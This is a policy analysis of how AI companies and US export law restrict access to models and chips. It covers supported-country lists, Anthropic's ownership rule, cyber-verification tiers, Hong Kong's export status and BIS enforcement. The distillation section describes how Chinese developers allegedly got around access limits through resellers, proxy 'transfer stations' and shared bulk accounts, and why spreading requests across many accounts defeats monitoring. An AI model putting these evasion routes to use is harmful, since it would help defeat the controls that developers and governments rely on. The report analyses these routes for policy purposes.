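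Secrecy makes it difficult to judge whether the process treats companies equally. A rival that was not at the August meeting can't easily learn when its model would need a review or what would count against it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published. Foreign governments face similar uncertainty. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

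The most capable cybersecurity models are still available only to selected users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the current version, to cyberdefenders and life scientists it has vetted through its own trusted access programmes.

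## How do AI companies decide which customers to serve?

Where the law requires no licence, an AI company decides who may use its models over a network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all start from a list of supported countries. Anthropic also considers who owns a customer, and it gives its most sensitive model only to applicants who can show a legitimate use for it. A customer who breaks these rules can lose its account, but breaking them is not in itself a violation of export law.

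### Supported-country lists

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Google's list of regions for its Gemini models all include Singapore and Taiwan. All three leave out mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. They differ on many other places. The table shows Anthropic's list as of April 2026 and the other two as of June.

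| Place | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No |
| Iraq | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethiopia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sudan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Afghanistan | No | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |

The companies serve some countries that are under US arms embargoes. Of the 22 embargoed countries that Perkins Coie named in early 2025, Anthropic supports five: Cambodia, Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. OpenAI and Google each support 14, though their lists differ. An Iraqi company would therefore struggle to get a licence for advanced chips but can use all three companies' models. This difference is reasonable because a developer can cut off a remote user at any time, but an exporter can't take back a chip.

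None of the lists gives a reason for leaving a country out. Ethiopia's absence from Anthropic's list, for example, may have more to do with local law or commercial priorities than with security.

The lists also cover different products. OpenAI has a separate list for its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Google's list covers the Gemini API and a developer tool, and Google directs people in places not on the list to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. That probably explains how Google could say in July 2026 that its AI products were available in Hong Kong.

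A location rule can depend on where a person is when they use the service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported one. Under such a rule, an American consultant could lose access on a trip to Shanghai, while a Chinese company's staff in Singapore could keep theirs.

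### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned by entities from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese groups could use foreign subsidiaries to access its technology and develop military applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* quotes Anthropic's concern that customers might build services that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping a US adversary advance in AI.

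Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the block as the first such limit by a US AI company. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". A company that gives up that much money probably takes the risk seriously, although the policy also fits the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly called for technological sanctions on China.

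Anthropic's rule covers more companies than the Affiliates Rule that BIS issued later the same month, because the owners do not have to be on any government list. It may also cover some companies that BIS's headquarters test does not. Two Chinese companies own 30% and 25% of the data-centre operator described earlier. BIS would probably treat the operator as Polish, but Anthropic would probably refuse to serve it because Chinese owners together hold 55%. It is less clear whether Anthropic would refuse a joint venture owned equally by Chinese and Polish partners. The Chinese share would fall just short of the ownership threshold, but Tom's Hardware reports that the policy also covers companies under Chinese control.

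Like the headquarters test, the rule applies regardless of what a customer does. A Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner can't use Claude even to translate repair manuals. A Singaporean software firm in which a Chinese military contractor holds 40% could keep its access if the contractor doesn't control it. Because the rule follows the list of supported countries, it also appears to shut out a Kenyan company with an Ethiopian majority owner, although Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule don't concern Ethiopia.

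### The Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both companies confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the US military believes have links to China's armed forces. Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court as "arbitrary and capricious".

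OpenAI and Google's sales of AI access to blacklisted Chinese firms were legal. *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026) explains that US export controls apply to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not a restricted location for AI software. Being on the 1260H list, which is separate from BIS's Entity List, does not stop a company from buying access to a model.

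OpenAI replied that it offers no direct access in mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its products in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. It added, "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the investigation, reports that OpenAI also said it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba in June because it suspected them of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). OpenAI said it had told the US government as well.

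Google pointed out that its terms of use in Hong Kong and Singapore ban distillation, and acknowledged that geographic limits alone are not enough because users can easily get around them. Anthropic had banned these customers but admitted that the ban was hard to enforce. It had begun blocking some workarounds only the week before.

The companies reached different results because they applied different rules to the same customer. Under a location rule, the Alibaba subsidiary counts as a Singaporean business, and Singapore is on every list of supported countries. An ownership rule requires the AI company to consider the subsidiary's parent in China. A group can satisfy a location rule by registering a subsidiary in a supported country and running its work from there, but to satisfy an ownership rule it would have to give up its majority stake or hide it.

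An ownership rule alone would admit some customers that a location rule refuses, such as the Hong Kong office of Goldman Sachs, an American bank. Anthropic requires customers to pass both tests, which keeps out more of the dangerous customers, and more of the harmless ones, than either test would alone.

OpenAI's policy depends on its ability to notice misuse. The Alibaba-linked accounts are evidence that it sometimes can, but also that harm may be done before it does. Closing an account does not erase the answers a customer has already collected, and a distiller can still use them to train another model.

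In response to the report, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called export controls the most effective way to outperform China in AI. The US government could apply them here by adding a subsidiary to the Entity List, as it did in November 2026 with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company in Singapore. But the list restricts exports, and lawyers still dispute whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

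### Applying for Claude Mythos 5.2

A customer's location and ownership are weak evidence of what it will do with a model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asks customers directly about their intended use. As with the June versions, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, most Claude applications still pass cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 but send biology questions to Opus 5. The public version, Fable 5.2, performed almost as well as Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research by AI agents, scoring 74.6% to Mythos's 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

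Security workers who need more can apply under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
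| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that documents from most countries are acceptable, so applicants do not need to be American. The June 2026 government order, by contrast, had restricted every foreign person.

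All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude. For Defense Access, an organisation must also attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the credentials its software uses) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must have stronger login protection and stop using long-lived keys.

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide independent evidence. An established testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with suitable certificates, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. These conditions help separate real security firms from shell companies, but they also exclude a competent firm that opened six months ago.

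Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

Approval covers an organisation's own systems by default, so a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Activities such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data are prohibited at every level. Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees violations of its policies. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days.

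The process resembles BIS's approval of validated end users, since the applicant supplies the evidence and an approved organisation can do things that others can't. But a single company usually decides, often in days, whereas BIS's process requires a unanimous vote of several government departments. Applicants can also deceive the company more easily. Anthropic can check a passport or a public accreditation, but for many of the security controls it initially relies on what the organisation says.

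The published requirements do not include a list of the applicant's owners. Anthropic's general ownership rule presumably still applies, and Anthropic can start checking ownership with the applicant's registration number, but a company register may not identify the people or companies that ultimately own the applicant.

Biology has similar programmes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions while the company worked with the US government on an access programme. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A vaccine institute that wants to study viral proteins would meet this requirement more easily than an advertising agency with the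 same request, wherever they are based.

### What the distillation advisory says about screening

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory lists the US models each company targeted.

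According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through the AI developers' own APIs, through cloud providers and through resellers whose systems automatically disguise user information. They also used a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" to get around geographic limits, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If an AI developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

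The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that these companies used it without permission to copy capabilities that American developers restrict. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. That defence answers the objection to the technique, but not the allegation that companies used proxies to break the terms of service.

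The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

The advisory is an accusation by one side of a technological rivalry, but there is other evidence. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. These companies also have a commercial interest in the complaint, but they could see the traffic on their own systems.

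If the allegations are right, supported-country lists did not keep determined Chinese developers out. The lists may still have made distillation slower or more expensive, but the advisory can't show how much more distillation would have happened without them.

It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's ownership rule. Claude was among the targets, but the alleged campaigns began at least eight months before Anthropic adopted the rule, so some of the extraction may predate it. Still, the methods would defeat either design, because a company can't check the owners of a customer it can't identify, and a request from a reseller may reveal neither the user's location nor employer.

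The Singapore subsidiaries were a different problem, because OpenAI and Google knew who those customers were. An ownership rule would have stopped those sales, but it would have stopped much distillation only if a large share of the requests came from openly Chinese-owned accounts rather than through proxies. The users OpenAI cut off in June had links to Alibaba, which suggests that some distillers can be identified, but a single case can't establish what share can be.

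Monitoring customers is also difficult at this scale. If a developer spread five million requests over 10,000 accounts between late 2024 and September 2026, each account would have sent about 500, or less than one a day. Many ordinary subscribers send more. To detect the campaign, the American company would have to notice similarities between accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that follow the same pattern.

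Purpose-based approval makes bulk accounts harder to obtain, since each organisation must identify itself and the higher levels limit the number of users. But it protects hacking and biology skills, while the distillers the agencies describe want reasoning and other general abilities, many of which the public versions also have. Protecting those general abilities requires safeguards that act on the requests themselves. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* reports that the June version of Fable treated distillation as another high-risk area. A distiller who triggered that safeguard would get an answer from a weaker model instead.

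## What does Hong Kong's change of export status show?

Until 2020, US export law treated Hong Kong as a cooperative trading partner, separate from mainland China. BIS then began treating the two as one destination, which moved every company in the city to a very different country tier at once.

### Separate treatment before 2020

Britain returned Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, after China had promised the city a high degree of autonomy until 2047. The United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992 let US agencies keep treating Hong Kong separately from China in trade and export control after the handover. According to guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security published before Hong Kong's export status changed, the city got favourable licensing in return for running its own import and export controls and cooperating with the multilateral regimes, the groups of countries that agree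 on which sensitive goods to control.

Some goods could therefore go from the United States to Hong Kong without a licence but needed one to continue to the mainland. An exporter who knew that goods were bound for the mainland had to follow the US rules for exports there. If the exporter didn't know, the United States depended on the Hong Kong buyer to apply for the licence and on Hong Kong's customs officers to catch buyers who didn't.

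In January 2017 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that suggests it was worried about this. From 19 April that year, anyone exporting goods controlled by the multilateral regimes to Hong Kong first had to obtain a copy of the buyer's Hong Kong import licence, or a written statement from the Hong Kong government that the buyer didn't need one. A company sending such goods onward from Hong Kong needed a Hong Kong export licence or a similar statement. According to BIS's *Revised China/Hong Kong Recordkeeping Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), the rule was meant to give greater assurance that goods passing through Hong Kong would have US authorisation for their final destination.

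The rule did not cover ordinary goods or electronic transfers of technology, which Hong Kong law did not control. It showed that BIS still trusted Hong Kong's government, since BIS responded to the risk of diversion by relying more on the city's licensing officials.

### The changes of 2020

The separate treatment ended within seven months, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) recounts.

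| Date in 2020 | Event | Effect on exporters |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | China announces plans for a national security law for Hong Kong | None |
| 27 May | The Secretary of State certifies that Hong Kong no longer warrants separate treatment | None yet |
| 30 June | BIS suspends the licence exceptions that favoured Hong Kong over the mainland | Many shipments now need a licence |
| 14 July | President Trump signs Executive Order 13936 | Agencies have 15 days to start removing the differences |
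| 23 December | BIS removes Hong Kong as a separate destination | The mainland's licence requirements apply |

Much of the practical effect came in June 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended license exceptions for Hong Kong. These included exceptions for low-value shipments, some technology and software, and computers, according to Mohawk Global's *EAR revised to reflect Hong Kong license suspensions*. In December BIS put Hong Kong in the same country groups as the mainland, including Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list. Rules on sales to Chinese military users then applied there too. By February 2021, BIS's *New China/Hong Kong Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) described Hong Kong as "generally treated as any other city in mainland China".

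A few procedural differences remained because Hong Kong still ran its own customs and export control systems. Exporters did not need the end-user statement that the Chinese government issues for some mainland shipments. BIS still required the Hong Kong government documents that it had asked for since 2017, even though it had justified the merger by saying that the US government could no longer distinguish exports to Hong Kong from exports to the mainland.

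### One computer before and after

The EAR have country tiers for computers that are separate from, and older than, the tiers of the AI Diffusion Framework. The computer tiers would apply if an American manufacturer sold a high-performance computer, controlled for national security reasons, to an engineering firm in Hong Kong. Hong Kong went from Computer Tier 1, the most favourable, to Computer Tier 3.

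| | Early 2020 | July to December 2020 | After 23 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's status | Separate, Computer Tier 1 | Separate, but without the Tier 1 exception | Part of China, Computer Tier 3 |
| Shipment without an individual licence | Possible under the Tier 1 exception | Only under an exception also open to the mainland | Only under an exception open to China |
| Review of a licence application | Policies for Hong Kong | Policies for Hong Kong | Policies for China |
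| Rules on Chinese military users | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply |
| Hong Kong import licence or statement | Required | Required | Required |

The engineering firm's supplier lost the Tier 1 exception although nothing about the firm had changed. It would have lost the exception even if the firm had used every earlier computer to design bridges. The supplier could apply for a licence, and the firm could try to become a validated end user. The December rule opened that status to organisations in Hong Kong because it was already available in China. Moving to a stricter tier therefore gave Hong Kong companies an entity-level route they had not had before.

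Hong Kong companies also lost an exception that had let them re-export certain goods if the re-export complied with an authorisation from Hong Kong's government. Through this exception, the United States had let Hong Kong officials make part of the decision. A favourable country tier is partly a judgement that the local government can and will control what leaves its territory.

### How Hong Kong came under the AI rules

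When BIS restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, the restrictions automatically covered Hong Kong, as did the 2025 framework and both main chip rules of 2026. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in "Macau or Country Group D:5", a phrase that includes Hong Kong without naming it.

The headquarters test then extended the change to Hong Kong companies abroad. Since November 2023, a shipping company headquartered in Hong Kong has counted as a Chinese customer when it buys advanced chips for its office in Rotterdam. Under the data-centre control of November 2026, it also counts as one if it rents computing power in Japan.

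The treatment of Macau suggests that these AI restrictions did not depend on the 2020 decision. BIS never merged Macau into its entry for China, but it restricts chip exports to both in the same way. It could have done the same for Hong Kong, and probably would have, because a gap in the chip rules next to the mainland technology centre of Shenzhen would have been easy to exploit.

The legal basis for the 2020 changes has since become less certain. On 17 July 2026 the Treasury announced that Executive Order 13936 had expired, according to Stratfor's *Washington Scales Back Policy That Treats Hong Kong Like China* (2026). BIS had written the changes into the EAR, so the order's expiry did not remove them, and BIS does not appear to have reversed them. But the order had also suspended the 1992 Act's provision for separate treatment as it applied to export controls, and it is unclear whether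 that provision now applies again.

### A judgement about autonomy, applied to companies

The Secretary of State's finding concerned Hong Kong's government. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's national security law had undermined the city's autonomy and so increased the risk that sensitive technology would reach unauthorised users in China, Iran or North Korea. The agency's notice contains no figures for diverted goods and no example of a Hong Kong company that had diverted any.

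The argument is plausible for goods that the Chinese government wants. If Beijing can direct Hong Kong's leaders, the city's customs officers may be unwilling to stop a shipment meant for a Chinese military laboratory. The argument is weaker for smuggling that Beijing has no interest in, because losing political autonomy does not by itself make a customs service less competent.

The loss of autonomy has also been uneven. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hong Kong* (2024), a report to Congress, describes the erosion as far more prominent in civil rights than in business. Hong Kong still had a freely convertible currency and a comparatively uncensored internet. The commission quotes Hanscom Smith, a former US consul general in the city, as saying Hong Kong "is not the Mainland". It also cites a CSIS study that found Hong Kong retained some autonomy but showed a clear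 trend towards losing more.

A country tier can't reflect differences between entities in the same place. In Hong Kong, an American bank, a university laboratory and a front company for smugglers all lost the same licence exceptions on 30 June 2020.

### Effects on licences and trade

BIS expected the December rule to add only four hours of paperwork for licence applications, or fewer than six applications at its estimate of 42.5 minutes each. The June suspension had already removed the exceptions, so this figure probably leaves out most of the effect of Hong Kong's change of status.

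National figures show a large increase in applications, but not how much of it came from Hong Kong. *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (The Wall Street Journal, 2022) reports that US officials approved 2,652 applications to export technology to China in 2020, or 94%, which implies a total of about 2,820. The approval rate fell to 88% in 2021, though the data were compiled differently. *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (Sumaira FH, 2023), citing a speech by a Commerce Department official, reports that officials reviewed 5,064 applications in 2022 and denied or returned about 26% of them.

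The 2022 total is about 80% higher than the 2020 total, but it includes re-exports and deemed exports, which the 2020 total may not. BIS also introduced its first major AI chip controls in October 2022, which required licences for goods that had not needed them before.

Moving Hong Kong into the China category would have raised China's count even if no exporter had changed its behaviour. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cites the decision on Hong Kong as an example of a policy change that affected how the government collects and reports export control data. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1* counts Hong Kong with China throughout its series on licence decisions from 2018 to 2022, which makes the years easier to compare but hides any change in Hong Kong's share.

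The change in Hong Kong's status would not have altered the licence requirements for most trade. The Wall Street Journal found that less than half a percent of the $125 billion in US exports to China in 2020, or under $625 million, required a licence. A Hong Kong shop could still order ordinary laptops without a licence after the change, provided the same laptops could go to Shanghai without one.

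The pandemic makes the trade figures harder to interpret. Hong Kong restricted travel for much of 2020 to 2022, and factories and shipping lines around the world had delays. Any of these could have reduced controlled exports to the city, while global demand for electronics could have increased them.

A better test would take goods that needed a licence for the mainland but not for Hong Kong, and compare shipments of them to Hong Kong and to Singapore before and after June 2020. Singapore also went through the pandemic but kept its export status. If sales to Hong Kong fell by 40% and sales to Singapore by 10%, the loss of status would probably explain much of the difference. The comparison would become unreliable after October 2022, because the chip controls covered Hong Kong but not Singapore.

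Data on what happens to goods after they arrive are also poor. US officials check less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong after shipment, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2026). The audit found BIS's enforcement inadequate. With so few checks, an absence of reported diversion would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

### What shipping records show about Russia

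Customs records give a more direct view of goods leaving Hong Kong. *Beneath the Harbor* (Bickett, 2024), a report for the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, used Russian records collected by C4ADS, a security research group in Washington. Hong Kong's semiconductor exports to Russia fell after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but by October they were nearly double their pre-war level.

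From August to December 2023, Hong Kong companies shipped about $2 billion of goods to Russia. Goods worth $750 million, almost two-fifths of the total, were on the list of "common high priority" items, the components that the United States and its allies consider most important to Russia's war effort. Shipments of these items averaged $150 million a month.

The foundation campaigns against the Hong Kong government, and Bickett argues for much tougher sanctions on the city. Still, the main figures come from customs declarations, which other researchers can check. The declarations can misstate a product's maker, however, and a component on the priority list may end up in a civilian machine. The $750 million therefore measures trade in sensitive types of goods, and the value of parts that reached weapons factories could be much lower.

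The records also can't show that the loss of special status failed, because the flow might have been larger without the 2020 change. Trade grew after Western sanctions on Russia closed many direct routes and made intermediaries more valuable. The records do show that large shipments of sensitive goods continued more than two years after BIS put Hong Kong in the same tier as the mainland.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026), by the investigative journalism network ICIJ, describes a newer report by the same foundation. The report found that traders in Hong Kong and mainland China had supplied Russia with hundreds of types of European-designed components, including products from NXP of the Netherlands and Infineon of Germany. Hong Kong's status under US export rules would not have affected any of these components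 that were outside US jurisdiction.

### Why did BIS list addresses in Hong Kong?

On 12 June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List without naming the companies there. Exporters then needed a licence to send goods covered by the listing to any company that used one of those addresses. BIS was targeting shell companies that sent restricted goods on to Russia. Several of these companies might share one Hong Kong office, and a new one could take over when BIS listed an old one.

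The country rules alone could not stop this trade because they left many goods unrestricted. The countrywide controls on China cover military and spacecraft items, goods controlled by the multilateral regimes, and commercial goods for military users (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A civilian trader in Hong Kong could buy many ordinary electronic parts without a licence, even though sending them on to Russia would violate US rules. Moving Hong Kong into the mainland's tier did not restrict these parts, because they did not need a licence for the mainland either.

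BIS could have required a licence for all electronics going to Hong Kong, but that would have affected thousands of shops, factories and offices to reach a much smaller number of smugglers. Entity listings let it impose wider restrictions on selected buyers.

Listing companies by name had its own weakness, because a new Hong Kong company takes only days to set up, while a US investigation can take months or years. Bickett calls pursuing individual firms "whack-a-mole". In one case Bickett describes, the United States sanctioned Arttronix International for sending drone parts to Iran, and the owner dissolved the company and resumed business as ETS International, which was not under sanctions when the report came out. In another case, the United States sanctioned 31 Hong Kong companies over ten rounds because of an Iranian oil network.

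Listing an address makes it slightly harder to replace a restricted company, since a new company at the same office is restricted too. But the owner can rent another office, and the listing also affects honest businesses. If a company-services firm provides a registered address for 200 businesses, five of which are fronts, listing that address restricts the 195 honest ones as well. Although the address appears on an entity list, listing it restricts companies by location, as a country rule does.

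Bickett recommends acting against the people and services behind the companies, including individual owners, logistics firms, insurers and registration agents. He also wants the United States to penalise banks that finance the trade. These measures would be harder to avoid because an owner can set up a new company in a few days but may struggle to find another bank. However, they would require more investigation, and restricting a large bank could harm many customers with no connection to smuggling.

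### Goldman Sachs and Claude

In April 2026 bankers at Goldman Sachs in Hong Kong lost access to Claude, though the US government had imposed no new rule. They had used it through the bank's internal AI platform, where ChatGPT and Gemini remained available, according to Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says*. The Financial Times reported that Goldman had consulted Anthropic, interpreted its contract strictly and concluded that staff in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product. Anthropic said it had never officially "supported" Claude in the city.

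JPMorgan followed in June, removing Claude from the models approved for its Hong Kong staff because of the usage terms in its licensing agreement, according to *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). Staff in other countries could still use it.

Hong Kong's export status does not explain why the banks treated the models differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies under the same export law, and none lists Hong Kong as a supported location. According to Private Banker International, multinational companies had got around such limits through global contracts and by hosting the service outside China. Goldman decided that its contract with Anthropic did not allow these workarounds, but it made no such decision about OpenAI or Google.

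The export order on Anthropic's newest models can't have caused Goldman's decision either, because the Commerce Department issued it on 12 June, after Goldman had decided. JPMorgan's decision became public six days after the order, but the reported reason was the contract, and the bank removed all Claude models, not just the two the order covered.

Nobody had accused Goldman's Hong Kong staff of misusing Claude, and a rule based only on ownership would have let them use it. But a rule based on location can also address risks that have little to do with the employer, such as data theft from a local office or a demand from local authorities. Neither Goldman nor Anthropic publicly gave such a reason, so how much these risks mattered is unknown.

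The restriction may still hurt the city. In *Hong Kong must wake up to the cold hard geopolitics of AI*, Chan (2026), a Hong Kong businessman, argues that the city's position as a financial centre weakens if bankers in Singapore and New York have tools that their colleagues in Hong Kong lack. Chan sees Claude's removal as a warning that AI has become a strategic asset. The effect on the banks' work is unknown. Staff who kept ChatGPT and Gemini could probably still do many of the same tasks, but a team that had built its software around Claude would have had to change it.

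More than 40 AI companies, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI, opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026, according to *星洲吸納逾40家AI企業與港競爭* (陳, 2026), an article on a Hong Kong news site that presents this as competition with Hong Kong. Access to models may be one reason they chose Singapore, but taxes, customers and the availability of staff could matter as much.

### The Hong Kong government's position

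The Hong Kong government has treated the AI companies' restrictions as a business matter. In December 2024, a legislator asked whether officials had discussed OpenAI's API limits with the company. The technology secretary, Sun Dong, replied in the government's *Helping enterprises leverage artificial intelligence technologies* that the city was a free market and respected companies' "commercial arrangements". He did not say whether officials had discussed the limits with OpenAI.

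Sun pointed to local alternatives instead. A research centre formed by teams from the city's universities was developing its own language models, and more than 40 government departments and bureaux were trialling a document tool. The government had also set aside HK$3 billion over three years, mainly to subsidise computing power for universities, research institutes and AI companies. These measures reduce the city's dependence on American developers, but they don't give a bank the same tools that its offices abroad have.

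The Hong Kong government responds much more sharply to US judgements about its autonomy. According to China Daily (2026), it said in April 2026 that it "strongly condemns and rejects" the State Department's latest report under the 1992 Act, and insisted that "one country, two systems" continued to work.

The Hong Kong government says that it fully enforces United Nations sanctions. The CFHK Foundation (2024) calls this false, citing Hong Kong companies' role in illicit shipping for North Korea. The city's leader, John Lee, said in October 2022 that Hong Kong would not enforce US sanctions on Russia. This refusal is better evidence for a country-level restriction than the general finding about autonomy, because it directly affects whether goods that reach Hong Kong will stay there. But it is little evidence of whether any particular buyer in the city intends to re-export them.

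## Which design can a regulator enforce?

Every access rule depends on some fact about the user that either officials or sellers have to check. US officials could easily find out that a shipment was going to Hong Kong, but they had much more trouble finding out what the buyer would do with it.

### What officials and sellers must find out

| Fact | How to check it | How quickly it can change | Usual error |
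|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Shipping papers, site visits, location signals | In days, if someone moves the chips | Admits dangerous remote users and re-exporters |
| Chain of owners | Company registers, share records, the customer's answers | With any sale of shares | Refuses harmless subsidiaries that disclose their owners |
| Customer's conduct | Intelligence reports, usage logs, audits | In hours | Depends on the default |
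| Personal nationality | Passport or residence permit | Rarely | Refuses harmless foreigners |

A destination rule is the easiest to apply on the day of the sale, because a shipping clerk can read the address on the order, but keeping that information up to date is harder. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Even a correct address doesn't identify the people using the chips over a network. Inside a restricted country, the usual error is instead that the rule refuses every harmless user.

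A seller may need records from several countries to trace a customer's owners, and much of the information comes from the customer. A Chinese investor with 48% of a company could buy another 3%, and so gain a majority, the week after the seller finishes checking. A subsidiary that names its Chinese parent also faces a restriction that it might avoid by hiding the parent behind a nominee shareholder.

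A customer's conduct is the most relevant fact for a regulator but the hardest to keep current, because the customer can switch to a different computing job within hours. The Entity List allows access to companies that officials know nothing about, so it tends to admit some that should be refused, while advance approval refuses unknown companies and tends to shut out some that should be admitted.

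A seller can easily establish one person's nationality, but it has to check every user and make sure nobody shares an account. Anthropic couldn't do this at short notice in June 2026.

### BIS's budget, staff and caseload

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for a much larger enforcement unit. The figures for the whole agency come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

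| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq also gives a figure of 1,077 positions for 2027, which is probably the agency's total. It calls them additional, but the increases it lists add up to only 425.

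Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, put enforcement funding for 2025 at $87 million. Funding had already grown by about 40% from that level when he told Congress that the volume and complexity of violations still plainly outpaced the resources.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, or roughly 120 per working day, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It processed nearly 38,000 in 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The average time per application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council (2026), which compared figures from BIS's reports. BIS points out that this is still well within the 90 days the law allows.

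Exporters of advanced technology describe much longer waits. In a survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents said their applications took more than 180 days on average. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But BIS's average covers all kinds of goods and presumably counts only completed applications, so an application that has been pending for a year wouldn't raise it.

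Understaffing is probably only part of the reason. Miller & Chevalier mention personnel turnover and the long government shutdown of late 2025. Several firms told CSIS that BIS's leaders seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage while they settled policy, and more licensing officers wouldn't shorten that delay.

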